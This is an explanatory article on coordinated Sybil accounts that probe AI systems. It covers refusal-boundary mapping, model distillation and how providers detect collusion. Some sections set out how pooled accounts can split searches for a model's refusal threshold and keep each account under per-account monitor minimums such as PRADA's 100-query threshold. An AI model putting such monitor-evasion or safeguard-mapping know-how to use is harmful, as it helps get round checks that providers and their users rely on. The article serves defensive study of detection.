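# Coordinated accounts that probe AI systems, and how providers tell them from independent users

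## Sybil accounts, collusion and what an AI provider can see

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic apply their usage limits and many of their abuse checks to individual accounts. Coordinated accounts weaken those checks. One party with many accounts, or several people with one each, can divide a set of queries among the accounts and pool the answers, while each account alone resembles an ordinary customer's. The aim may be to learn which requests a model refuses, or to collect enough of its answers to train a competing model. Most of the campaigns that companies have publicly reported were attempts to copy a model.

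An *account* is whatever the provider's system treats as one customer. Its *operator* is the person or organisation that controls it. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between an "identity" and an "entity" in *Identity Amortization*, a study of what fake accounts cost to set up. They point out that a system that cannot tell whether identities share a controller can count identities but not entities. A *Sybil account* is one of several accounts that a single operator presents as different users. *Colluding accounts* is a broader term for accounts that pool queries or answers, whether one operator or several people run them. *Probing* means sending queries to learn how a system behaves rather than to use the answers for an ordinary task.

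### Douceur's result

*The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, is the classic paper on this problem. It examines peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store each other's files or run each other's calculations. These networks rely on redundancy. For example, they copy a file to several computers so that no single bad machine can lose it. If one machine has registered under five names and receives all five copies, the redundancy gives no protection. Douceur called this forging of identities a Sybil attack.

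His model is kind to the defender. Every message arrives, no attacker can block anyone else's traffic, and no attacker can break the cryptography. The machines know each other only through messages. Douceur left out direct cables between them, because a cable would itself be a centrally supplied proof that a distinct machine sits at the far end. With no authority to vouch for anyone, the only direct evidence that two identities belong to two parties is that together they do something one party could not, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same short interval. Douceur proved four limits on this kind of evidence:

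- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest machine that the system admits can pass as ρ machines. If the system has to accept an ordinary laptop, someone with the power of a hundred laptops gets a hundred identities.
- If the system tests newcomers at different times, the number has no limit, since the attacker frees the same resources after each test and uses them again.
- If the system accepts anyone for whom *q* accepted identities vouch, attackers who obtain *q* identities can vouch for as many more as they like.
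- If the honest machines do not coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can collect vouchers from them in batches. With 1,000 honest machines and 100 vouchers required, it can pass as ten.

Without a central authority, a defence works only if the parties have nearly equal resources, the whole system tests every identity at the same moment, and each identity needs more vouchers than there are failures in the system. Douceur proved only what follows when these conditions are not met, and his view that no large system can meet them is a judgement about practice.

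An AI provider is better placed than Douceur's machines because it is a central authority that decides who gets an account, but it usually doesn't know who is behind each one. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but Douceur offered no method to ensure that each party gets exactly one certificate. In practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, and the authority must also discover and revoke lost or stolen identities. A provider that asks only for an email address or a phone number leaves this work to whoever issues them. Douceur warned against relying on an outside authority in this way without realizing it. The storage system CFS, for example, derived a machine's identity partly from its network address, and so relied on addresses being allocated centrally.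 A proposed privacy feature of the newer internet protocol IPv6 would have undone much of that central allocation.

Borrowed authority also costs an attacker less than it seems to, since one phone number can often verify several accounts. In Maleki and colleagues' formula, a number costs *K* and supports up to *m* accounts, and each account costs a further *c* that sharing can't reduce. If each account has its own number, *g* accounts cost *g*(*K* + *c*). If accounts share numbers, they cost *K*⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc*, where the brackets mean rounding up. With invented figures of $1 per number, five accounts per number and 10 cents per account, a hundred accounts cost $30 instead of $110. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues calculated that assuming one number per account overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also cite an earlier measurement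 of Google accounts, in which 58% of abusive accounts used phone numbers that supported five or more accounts.

### Five arrangements that look alike

When many accounts send similar queries in the same week, several explanations are possible, and these explanations differ in more than who controls the accounts.

| Arrangement | Who controls the accounts | Who originates the queries | Does anyone pool the answers? |
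|---|---|---|---|
| One operator with many accounts | The operator | The operator, its staff or its software | Usually |
| Several people who cooperate | Each person controls their own | The same people | Yes |
| Shared or resold access | Whoever currently has the password or key | Several people, often strangers to the account holder | Usually not |
| Relay | The relay's operator | The relay's customers | The relay can, since every answer passes through it |
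| Independent users with a common source | Each person controls their own | The same people, or a script they all downloaded | No |

Douceur's result concerns only the top row. A perfect identity check that limited each person to one account would eliminate Sybil accounts, but it wouldn't stop people from cooperating, because each of them is who they claim to be. A provider needs evidence about conduct to act against cooperation.

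Shared and resold access also breaks the link between account holder and operator. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys (the strings a program uses to identify itself to a service) and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. During that time, the account details identified the victim of the theft, although the criminals were sending the queries.

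A *relay* is a service that forwards its own customers' requests to another provider's model through accounts it controls. Unlike someone who only sells a password, a relay's operator can keep the requests and responses that pass through it. Anthropic has alleged, as reported in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), that the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek routed live customer conversations through its model Claude and used the responses as training data. If so, those customers had ordinary purposes, and only the operator was collecting data. Bulk copying and unrelated customers' requests can also pass through the same relay. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed the two.

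*Benign coordination* is similar behaviour among accounts with an innocent cause. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives the examples of a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems and a company whose scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. The company does control all of its accounts, but it has done nothing wrong. Whether accounts share an operator and whether they have a bad purpose are separate questions, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

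### What a provider records

According to its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects ordinary users' names, contact details, dates of birth, payment information and transaction histories, along with their prompts and uploaded files. It also collects the network (IP) address, browser type and settings, time zone, the date and time of each request, and the device's name, operating system and identifiers. If users have had to verify their identity or age, it collects the information they gave to do so. It also receives information from security partners. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists much the same categories, but explicitly includes the model's answers and adds "probabilistic identifiers", which recognise a returning device by likelihood rather than by an exact match.

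Few of these records reveal much about an operator on their own. Account holders choose what name and email address to give. A payment card points to a payer, so the same card on forty accounts suggests one operator, but an employer who pays for forty staff leaves the same trace. A household, an office or a university may share a network address. (Khilar's experiments use a public log of chatbot conversations in which a scrambled network address stands in for each account, and Khilar notes that this merges people behind a shared address.) A device identifier is stronger evidence, though people share machines and one operator can own several. Times of use show habits. Queries and answers show what somebody wanted, but reveal who they are only incidentally. Any recorded feature that suggests two accounts have a common operator is a *linking signal*, and investigators generally need several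 that agree. Anthropic attributed the copying campaigns it reported in February 2026 through correlated network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators, in some cases with corroboration from other companies that had seen the same actors.

Identity checks give direct evidence about a person. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* announced that from July 8, 2026 the company may ask consumer users to confirm their age or identity, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reported that the data include facial geometry. Such a check establishes who was present at the time, but not who types the queries a month later or for whom.

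The public policies also cover only part of the traffic. Anthropic's July changes do not apply to its business plans or developer platform, and OpenAI's policy excludes content it processes for business customers, including those who use its API. Separate contracts govern that data. This leaves a large gap for outsiders who want to know what providers can see, because Anthropic found that the account networks it investigated spread their traffic across its API and third-party cloud platforms. On a cloud platform, the cloud company presumably holds the payment record.

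### Why people pool queries, and who else probes

One purpose of probing is to map the *refusal boundary*, the line between the requests an AI system answers and those its provider has trained and configured it to decline. Someone who knows where the line is can stay just inside it. Mapping it depends less on what an answer says than on whether the system gives one, so a modest number of well-chosen queries may be enough. There is little public evidence that coordinated groups do this. Anthropic writes that persistent threat actors "continuously test our safeguards", which is evidence of probing but does not show that the actors pooled accounts to do it.

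Copying a model's capability takes far more queries. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. It becomes a violation when someone distils another company's model against its terms of service. Khilar says this is attractive because a leading model is expensive to train and cheap to query. A distiller wants the full text of many good answers on valuable subjects or, in some of the campaigns Anthropic described, tens of thousands of distinct tasks for training a model by trial and error. Using many accounts helps the distiller collect this material as well as avoid detection. Anthropic interpreted synchronised traffic across one group of accounts as load balancing, which raises throughput and keeps the work going when one account fails.

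Pooling can also hide a single task. An operator can split a job that a provider would decline as a whole into pieces that look ordinary, give each account a piece, and assemble the answers outside the provider's view. Douceur mentions peer-to-peer systems that similarly divide a task among several remote sites so that no site can leak all of it. An AI provider has an advantage over those sites because it receives every piece, though under unrelated names, unless the operator has also divided the work among several providers.

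Many people have good reasons to probe AI systems. Auditors and academic researchers test whether a model refuses the right requests and answers the rest, journalists check a company's claims, and customers compare models before they buy. Their queries are systematic, repetitive and often close to the refusal boundary, much like an adversary's. In Khilar's experiments, harmless groups that ran a standard set of mathematics questions from three or ten accounts set off a coordination detector in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as simulated distillation did. Special access for such users can also be abused. According to Anthropic, the pathways people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts were educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and the company has tightened verification for all of them.

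### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision

Any method for finding coordinated accounts will miss some and flag some innocent ones. Three figures measure how often this happens. The *detection rate* is the share of coordinated cases the method flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent cases it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are actually coordinated.

If a service has 1,000 accounts, of which 50 collude, a detector might flag 40 of the colluders and 19 of the 950 innocent accounts. Its detection rate is then 40/50, or 80%, and its false-alarm rate is 19/950, or 2%. Its precision is 40/59, or about 68%, so roughly one in three flagged accounts is innocent. Precision depends on how common colluders are as well as on the detector, so the same detection and false-alarm rates would give much lower precision on a service where colluders were rarer.

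A "case" can be an account, a group of accounts or a week of traffic, and published figures often mix these. The difference matters because a detector can catch most campaigns and still miss most of the accounts in them. Khilar planted 50 colluding accounts in real chat traffic and had them send generated mathematics problems. One detector raised an alarm in 93% of the weeks with such a campaign and in 0.7% of the weeks without one. When it raised an alarm, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12–31% of the colluders present, or about 6 to 16 of the 50.

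## How pooled queries locate a refusal boundary

Someone who can only send requests and read replies can treat a refusal system as a function with two outputs, "answer" and "decline". Well before chatbots existed, computer scientists worked out how many queries it takes to learn about such a function, often using spam filters as the motivating example. Their results give a first estimate of what a group of accounts could find out, although language models don't satisfy several of the assumptions behind them.

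### How much one reply reveals

A reply with two possible outcomes carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If the chance of a refusal is *p*, the average information in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The reply to an ordinary request yields far less than one bit of information about the refusal boundary. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical questions, counted explicit refusals by four models in nine languages, with 400 responses per language. GPT-4o had the highest overall rate, 0.44%, and Gemini-3-Flash refused nothing. At 0.44%, a reply gives about 0.04 bits, so it would take about 25 such questions to learn as much as one query with even odds of refusal can reveal. Questions that sound harmful but aren't lie closer to the boundary and are much more informative. In *AOR-Bench*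 (2026), a test of models that take audio input, three Gemini models refused between 48% and 56% of such questions on average, which is close to a full bit per reply.

Telling a refusal from an answer also takes some care. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared two ways of counting refusals. A search for standard refusal phrases at the start of replies put the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 32.8%, but two other language models that judged the whole reply put it at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the phrase search undercounted refusals, at 7.0% against 11.5%. A reply that is partial or gives reasons may reveal more than one bit, while a vaguer reply reveals less.

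### Splitting a search among accounts

Suppose someone could arrange requests in a line from 1 to 1,000, and the system answers every request before some unknown threshold and declines every request from that threshold on. One account can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, starting with request 500. If the system declines, the threshold is at 500 or earlier, and if it answers, the threshold is later. Each reply halves the range, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so about ten queries are enough. The account has to send them one at a time, because each query depends on the previous reply.

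Nine accounts could instead query positions 100, 200 and so on up to 900 at once. Their combined replies leave 100 possible positions, a second round leaves ten, and a third leaves one. The search takes 27 queries, or three per account. In general, *m* accounts that each send one query per round cut the range into *m* + 1 parts, so *N* positions take ⌈log *N* / log(*m* + 1)⌉ rounds.

| Accounts | Rounds | Queries per account | Total queries |
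|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| 31 | 2 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 1 | 999 |

Pooling saves time and means each account sends fewer queries, but it doesn't reduce the total needed. Here the total rises, because queries sent at the same time can't use each other's replies. A patient group could avoid the increase by having ten accounts take turns at the halving search, sending one query each, but it would still need ten queries. The benefit of sharing is clearer when compared with nine people searching alone, who would send 90 queries in total to learn the same thing.

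Two accounts can also narrow down the threshold much further together than either can alone. An account that has seen the system answer at position 200 still has 800 possible thresholds to consider, and one that has seen a refusal at position 400 has 400, but together they have only 200. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that uses a similar calculation for decision trees, which are models that sort inputs into box-shaped regions using a series of cut-offs. For each region, the monitor records the smallest and largest value of each feature that a user has tried. When it merges two users' records, the combined box also includes the space between their points, so the pair can cover more than the sum of what each covered. This works because every input in one of a tree's regions gets the same output, which nobody can assume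 of a language model.

### Filters with many features

Most filters weigh many features at once, and there is no single line to search along. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, observed that an adversary seldom needs a full map. A spammer has an ideal message that the filter blocks, and wants the closest message that gets through. Lowd and Meek describe a message *x* as a list of features and give it a cost,

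*a*(*x*) = Σ *aᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *xᵢᵃ*|,

where *xᵢᵃ* is the value of feature *i* in the ideal message and *aᵢ* is how much it hurts the spammer to change that feature. A type of filter is learnable, in their sense, if some method always finds the cheapest message that passes, and the number of queries grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. A weaker version of the definition accepts any message within a fixed factor of the lowest cost.

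Their adversary knows which features the filter uses and the cost of each change, can submit any combination of feature values, and already has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. Under these assumptions, filters that add up weighted features and block anything above a threshold are easy to evade. If the features can take any numerical value, the adversary can find a passing message whose cost is as close to the minimum as it likes. It measures each feature's weight with a one-dimensional search, so the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

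Features that are simply present or absent, such as words, make the problem harder. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether one such feature ever affects the outcome is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general solution is known. If all changes count equally, an adversary can still efficiently find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. Even that can fail for more complicated rules. If a rule passes only two of all possible messages, an adversary who has the worse one can find the better one only by luck or by trying nearly every message.

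Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to filters with curved boundaries. They require either the blocked set or the allowed set to be *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The filter must also be fixed and deterministic. Let *D* be the number of features and *L* the number of halving steps that give the desired precision. For a convex blocked set and the cost function above, they found that:

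- a simple method needs on the order of *L* × *D* queries;
- a better one needs on the order of *L* + √*L* × *D*;
- no method can guarantee success with fewer than the larger of *D* and *L*.

With 100 features and 16 halving steps, these come to 1,600, 416 and 100, leaving out constant factors. When the allowed set is convex, their method needs on the order of *D*⁵ queries, or ten billion for 100 features, which is efficient only in the theoretical sense. If changes to a message are measured by straight-line distance and the blocked set is convex, the number of queries can grow exponentially with *D*. The number needed to trace the whole boundary of a convex set can also grow exponentially, which supports Lowd and Meek's point that finding one good message takes far fewer queries than mapping the boundary.

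The simple method is easy to divide among accounts. Each halving step tests up to 2*D* independent points, so with 100 features, 200 accounts could finish in 16 rounds with at most 16 queries each. The better method saves queries by following one direction for several steps before checking the rest, which leaves less work to do in parallel. Both methods search outward from the message the adversary wants to send. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the adversary's intentions much easier to infer, but they set covertness aside because they were studying the worst case. A group that also wanted to look innocent would presumably need more queries than their bounds suggest.

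### When the same request gets different replies

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a system may decline a request once and answer it the next time. The thing to learn is then a probability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines the refusal probability of a request *x* as

*P*(refuse | *x*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*),

where the sum runs over a list of refusal phrases *y*.

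If the system in the example with 1,000 positions declines 70% of the time on one side of the threshold and 30% of the time on the other, a single reply indicates the wrong side 30% of the time. Asking *n* times at each position and taking the majority answer reduces this error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance of a wrong majority to exp(−2*n*γ²), where γ is the distance between the refusal rate and 50%, here 0.2. This limit is at or below 1% when *n* is at least ln(100) / (2 × 0.2²), or 57.6, so 58 repeats at each position are enough.

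With 58 repeats per position, the ten-query search grows to 580 queries, and the nine-account search grows from 27 to 1,566, or 174 per account. The chance of error is at most 1% at each position, so the chance of at least one error across ten positions is up to 10%. Keeping the risk for the whole halving search to 1% would take 87 repeats per position, or 870 queries. Hoeffding's bound overestimates the repeats needed; an exact calculation for the 70/30 case gives a little over 30 instead of 58.

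Repeats of a query can run at the same time, unlike the steps of a halving search, which each depend on the previous result. Fifty-eight accounts can each ask once, and the group can take the majority answer. Noise therefore adds the kind of work that is easiest to divide among accounts.

A sudden jump in the refusal rate from 30% to 70% is unrealistic. If the rate climbs gradually, it passes through 50% at the boundary. As a search closes in on the boundary, the gap γ between the refusal rate and 50% shrinks, and the number of repeats needed grows in proportion to 1/γ².

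| Refusal rates on the two sides | γ | Repeats for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.40 | 15 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.20 | 58 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.10 | 231 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.05 | 922 |
| 51% and 49% | 0.01 | 23,026 |

Finding the band of requests where a system becomes unreliable takes fairly few queries, but drawing a line inside that band takes a great many. The line may not be very useful anyway, since the system accepts or refuses those requests almost at random.

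Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how wide the band is for four small open models. He sent each model 876 harmful prompts under 20 sampling settings, for 70,080 responses in all, and had another model label each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts got more than one label. Most of these prompts flipped only occasionally, and fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed on only 6.7–12.0% of all prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, and 90.3% of the time at temperature one. So a few repeats would be enough for most prompts, and the 70/30 example is pessimistic.

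The exceptions were concentrated in particular subjects. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable in this sense, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Larsen sorted the prompts into subjects by keyword after the fact, so these groupings are rough. Some of the apparent flips were errors by the judging model. The results come from models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and may not hold for the much larger ones that leading companies sell.

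### Where language models break the assumptions

An outsider doesn't know which features a language model uses, whereas Lowd and Meek assumed that the adversary already knew the features. Text also changes a word at a time rather than continuously, so it is closer to their hard case than to their easy one. Requests have no natural order like that of the 1,000 positions on the line, and refused requests need not form a convex region in any representation an outsider could use.

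Refusals can also come from either the model itself or a provider's classifier that stops a request before or during generation. Jordan counted the two separately and found a substantial number of classifier blocks only for Opus 5. An outsider sees a refusal if any layer declines, so the blocked set they observe combines those of all the layers. The union of two overlapping convex regions is generally not convex, so Nelson and colleagues' guarantee for convex blocked sets can fail even if each layer's blocked set is convex. An outsider who can't tell which layer declined may also attribute one layer's behaviour to another.

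Context is a further difficulty, because a model can answer a request in one context and refuse it in another. *RefusalBench* (2026) put biology research prompts to models in five framings and collected 180 replies per model and framing. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate stayed between 94.4% and 100% across the framings, while Amazon Nova Pro refused nothing in three of them and 86.7% in another. Earlier turns in a conversation matter too, though less predictably. In one of Jordan's experiments, nine models received 60 questions that each asked for a negative verdict on some class of institution. When a harmless factual question came first, every model answered fewer of them, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. The same change had no such effect on prompts from public benchmarks. Two accounts that send the same request in different contexts may therefore face different refusal boundaries, and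 pooling their replies would then make either boundary harder to locate.

Providers also change their systems without announcing it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 encyclopedia passages on 421 topics every two weeks. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more material related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began to refuse material on medication abortion. The researchers could not see what caused these changes. A search that takes weeks may mix replies from before and after such a change, which gives a group another reason to work in parallel.

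Compressing a model can change which topics it refuses. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that Perplexity had retrained to remove political censorship. A compressed copy, which stored each of the model's numbers in 8 bits, refused ten groups of topics that the uncompressed copy discussed freely. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the compressed copy, while its developers had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

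### What refusal audits have managed to map

With so many assumptions broken, the best evidence on how much an outsider can learn comes from researchers who have tried. Rager and colleagues tried to list every topic that a model refuses. They tested their method on Tulu-3-8B, an open model, because its published safety-training data cover 36 topics and gave them a record of refusals to check against. The method recovered 30 of the 36 topics, or 83%, with a budget of 1,000 prompts. (The abstract says 31, but the breakdown by category adds up to 30, which matches the 83%.) Asking the model what it refuses recovered 28 topics, or about 78%, with fewer prompts. On a DeepSeek model, however, asking missed the politically sensitive topics that the fuller method found.

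A thousand queries can produce a good list of the topics a small model refuses. Rager and colleagues counted a topic as refused if the model declined at least half of the requests they tried on it, so the list shows roughly where the refusals are, but very little about where within a topic they begin. The topics that both methods missed concerned the style or form of a request more than its subject. The method also relies on an interface feature that OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's services didn't support at the time, so the result may not apply to them.

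In a larger and more recent survey, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six current models in August 2026, for 45,984 conversations in all. The collections differ greatly in how much they reveal about the refusal boundary. Models refused 0.4–2.8% of prompts from XSTest, an older set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, and 15.2–45.2% from FalseReject, a newer set of the same kind. On the harmful collections, they refused 59.7–98.4%. Jordan then sent each refused prompt, except those from the harmful collections, four more times to the model that had refused it. The size of that second pass implies 4,518 such refusals across the six models. In only 399 of them, about 9%, did the model sometimes answer and sometimes refuse.

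These 399 cases are the closest thing in the published audits to a sample of the boundary. They were very unevenly distributed across models, with nine for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30 for Opus 5 and 144 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The count is probably low, because Jordan didn't retest prompts that a model answered the first time, and the model would have refused some of those on another try. Even so, the count suggests that most refusals on public test prompts are stable, and that most of a group's queries would fall far from the boundary unless the group already had a good idea of where to look.

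A refusal boundary found on one system also may not match the next system's. Rager and colleagues found that the models they tested refused similar topics related to illegal activities but differed widely on politics. Models can differ widely on technical subjects too. In the baseline framing of *RefusalBench*, Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the biology prompts and Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6%. A group interested in several providers would have to repeat much of the work for each, and some of it again after each update.

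None of these researchers set out to study coordinated accounts, but their figures measure how much a given number of queries reveals, whether one account sends them or many. Divided among 100 accounts, Rager and colleagues' 1,000 prompts come to ten per account. Jordan's first pass comes to about 77 per account for each model, or about 11 a day over a week, which is too few to stand out to a monitor that counts each account's queries separately.

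## Why monitoring one account at a time misses collusion

Besides counting an account's queries, a provider can use *stateful monitoring*, which judges each query together with earlier ones and can reveal a pattern that no single query shows. But if the monitor considers only earlier queries from the same account, a group can split its queries among accounts to keep each history short and ordinary. In Khilar's experiments, monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught the easiest campaign in at most 1% of weeks, compared with 93% for a monitor that looked across the whole population. The per-account test also raised false alarms in about 5% of weeks without a campaign, so an overly strict threshold doesn't explain the misses.

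The best-known early monitors protected image classifiers, models that assign each picture to a category. Newer work has surpassed these monitors, but they show clearly how much a monitor's effectiveness depends on whose queries it stores.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) wanted to detect people copying a classifier. Copiers at the time often started with a few natural pictures and altered them in regular steps to find where the classifier's answer changed. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an ordinary client's pictures to roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the distances between altered pictures to cluster around a few values.

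For each new picture, PRADA finds the closest earlier picture that the same client sent and that the classifier put in the same category, and it records the distance between the two. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

*W* = (Σ *aᵢ* *x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)².

Here *x*₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in increasing order, *x̄* is their mean, and the constants *aᵢ* are derived from the normal distribution. *W* is close to 1 when the distances fit that distribution, and PRADA raises an alarm when *W* falls below a chosen threshold.

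With a threshold of 0.96 on a model that read handwritten digits, PRADA raised no false alarms and detected three copying methods after 120, 130 and 5,560 queries. The method that took longest to detect began with 5,000 random pictures, and PRADA caught it soon after the method changed its approach. On a model that read traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of four copying methods. At 0.94, PRADA also caught that method but raised many false alarms on innocent sequences of photographs in which a car approaches a single sign.

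PRADA checks each client's queries separately, and Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that someone with enough clients could get around it. It needs at least 100 queries from a client before it runs its test. One of the copying methods they tested used 1,600 queries against the digit model. If 17 clients had split those queries evenly, each would have sent fewer than 100, and PRADA would never have run its test.

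PRADA has also become less effective against single accounts. *D-ADD* (2025), which describes a later defence against model copying, reports that PRADA is insensitive to several newer copying methods, including one that queries the model with ordinary pictures from another collection. These methods don't produce the unusual distances that PRADA detects. Distilling a language model with ordinary-looking prompts is probably more like these methods than the ones PRADA was built to catch.

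### Near-duplicate queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a way to detect a different kind of attacker, who tries to change a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gets it wrong. An attacker who can only send queries usually needs thousands of nearly identical pictures to find such a change. The detector uses a neural network to convert each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures end up close together. It then measures the average distance from a new picture to its 50 nearest neighbours among the same user's stored queries. The provider closes the account if this average is below a threshold, set so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

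Chen and colleagues expected attackers to open new accounts, so they measured how many accounts an attacker would lose. One standard attack set off 288 detections in 14,720 queries, and another set off 6,377 in 325,200. Both rates are about one detection every 51 queries, the most the design allows, because the detector needs 50 earlier pictures and clears its memory after each detection. The detector performed almost perfectly on each account, but every new account still got about 50 queries before the detector could react.

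The most effective attack they found would have required 97 accounts. They also calculated that if the detector stored 10,000 queries, staying undetected with a single account would cost about $1,500 in query fees for one successful picture. Without a detector, the fees would be $20. At the invented prices used earlier for phone-verified accounts, using 97 accounts would add about $30 to that $20. Storing each account's queries therefore makes it expensive to misuse a single account, but this helps only if attackers can't get more accounts cheaply.

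*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by comparing each query with earlier queries from all accounts. It rounds a picture's pixel values and slides a window, usually 20 values long, along them one value at a time. It turns each window's contents into a hash, a number that changes unpredictably if any value in the window changes and that nobody can feasibly turn back into pixels. A small colour picture with 3,072 values produces 3,053 hashes, and Blacklight keeps the 50 that come first in numerical order as the picture's fingerprint. If enough of these hashes match those in an earlier fingerprint, it flags the query. Storing fingerprints instead of pictures also reduces what a shared log could leak.

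Blacklight detected every attack in the tests. It caught four of the five kinds within two to six queries and flagged more than 90% of their queries. The fifth kind took longer to detect, but still fewer than 40 queries on average. Li and colleagues assumed that attackers would have many accounts, so Blacklight rejects flagged queries instead of banning accounts. No attack succeeded against it within 100,000 queries.

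When Li and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' detector in the same way, it flagged under 2% of attack queries, and 78–100% of attacks succeeded. One detection in 51 queries is just under 2%, so the low flagging rate follows from the detector's design. The comparison is a little unfair, because Chen and colleagues designed the detector for closing accounts, not for rejecting individual queries.

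| Monitor | What raises an alarm | Whose earlier queries it uses | Effect of adding accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Distances that don't fit a bell curve | The same client's | Each client can stay under the 100-query minimum |
| Chen and colleagues | A picture too close to 50 earlier ones | The same user's | Each new account gets about 50 queries |
| Blacklight | A fingerprint that matches an earlier one | Everyone's | None |

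Blacklight can ignore which account sent a picture because strangers hardly ever send nearly identical ones. Successive pictures in an attack were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary pictures. Text is different, since hundreds of students may paste in the same homework question. A group copying a language model also has little reason to send near-duplicates, because it learns more from varied prompts. Li and colleagues left language for future work.

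*AdvQDet* (2024) describes a later detector of this type, which also finds the earlier query most similar to each new one. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) also cite a 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-Box Attacks*.

### Measuring what a group has learned

The monitors above look for suspicious patterns in queries. Kesarwani and colleagues instead proposed two ways to estimate how much of a decision tree each user or group of users could already reconstruct. The model's owner chooses a percentage, and the monitor sends a warning when a user or group passes it.

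In the first, the monitor plays the part of the copier. It trains its own decision tree on a user's queries and the replies to them, then tries the tree on a set of examples *S* that the owner has supplied. A good tree sorts the examples into regions that each contain mostly one category. *Entropy* measures how mixed the categories are, so the monitor calculates how much the tree reduces it:

gain = Entropy(*S*) − Σ (|*Sₗ*| / |*S*|) × Entropy(*Sₗ*),

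where *Sₗ* is the set of examples that land in region *l*. The estimate is this gain as a percentage of the gain from the owner's own tree. For a group, the monitor trains one tree on everyone's queries together. This means storing every query and repeatedly training new trees, which becomes slow on a busy service.

The second method uses the boxes described earlier, which mark the range of values a user has tried in each region. Multiplying the widths of a box's sides gives its volume. The monitor adds up the volumes for each category *c*, divides by the category's full volume, and weights the result by *p꜀*, the share of the training data in that category:

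estimate = Σ *p꜀* × (volume covered in *c* / full volume of *c*).

Suppose a decision tree has a 10-by-10 region. One user has tried values from 0 to 2 on both features, and another has tried values from 3 to 5. Each has covered 4% of the region. A single box around both users' queries runs from 0 to 5 on both features and covers 25%. The method works only for numerical features, and it requires identifying which region each query fell into.

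To test it, Kesarwani and colleagues simulated ten users who all ran a known method for copying decision trees at the same time. The monitor then estimated how much the best-informed group of a given size had learned. After 1,000 queries from each user, the second method gave these results:

| Users who pool their queries | Estimated share of the tree learned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 69% |

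If the owner had set the alarm at 50%, a monitor that checked users separately would not have triggered it, because no single user was above 28%. A monitor that also checked groups of three would have triggered it, though by only one percentage point, because three users together reached 51%. They would have reached 84% if each had learned a different 28%, so much of what they learned overlapped.

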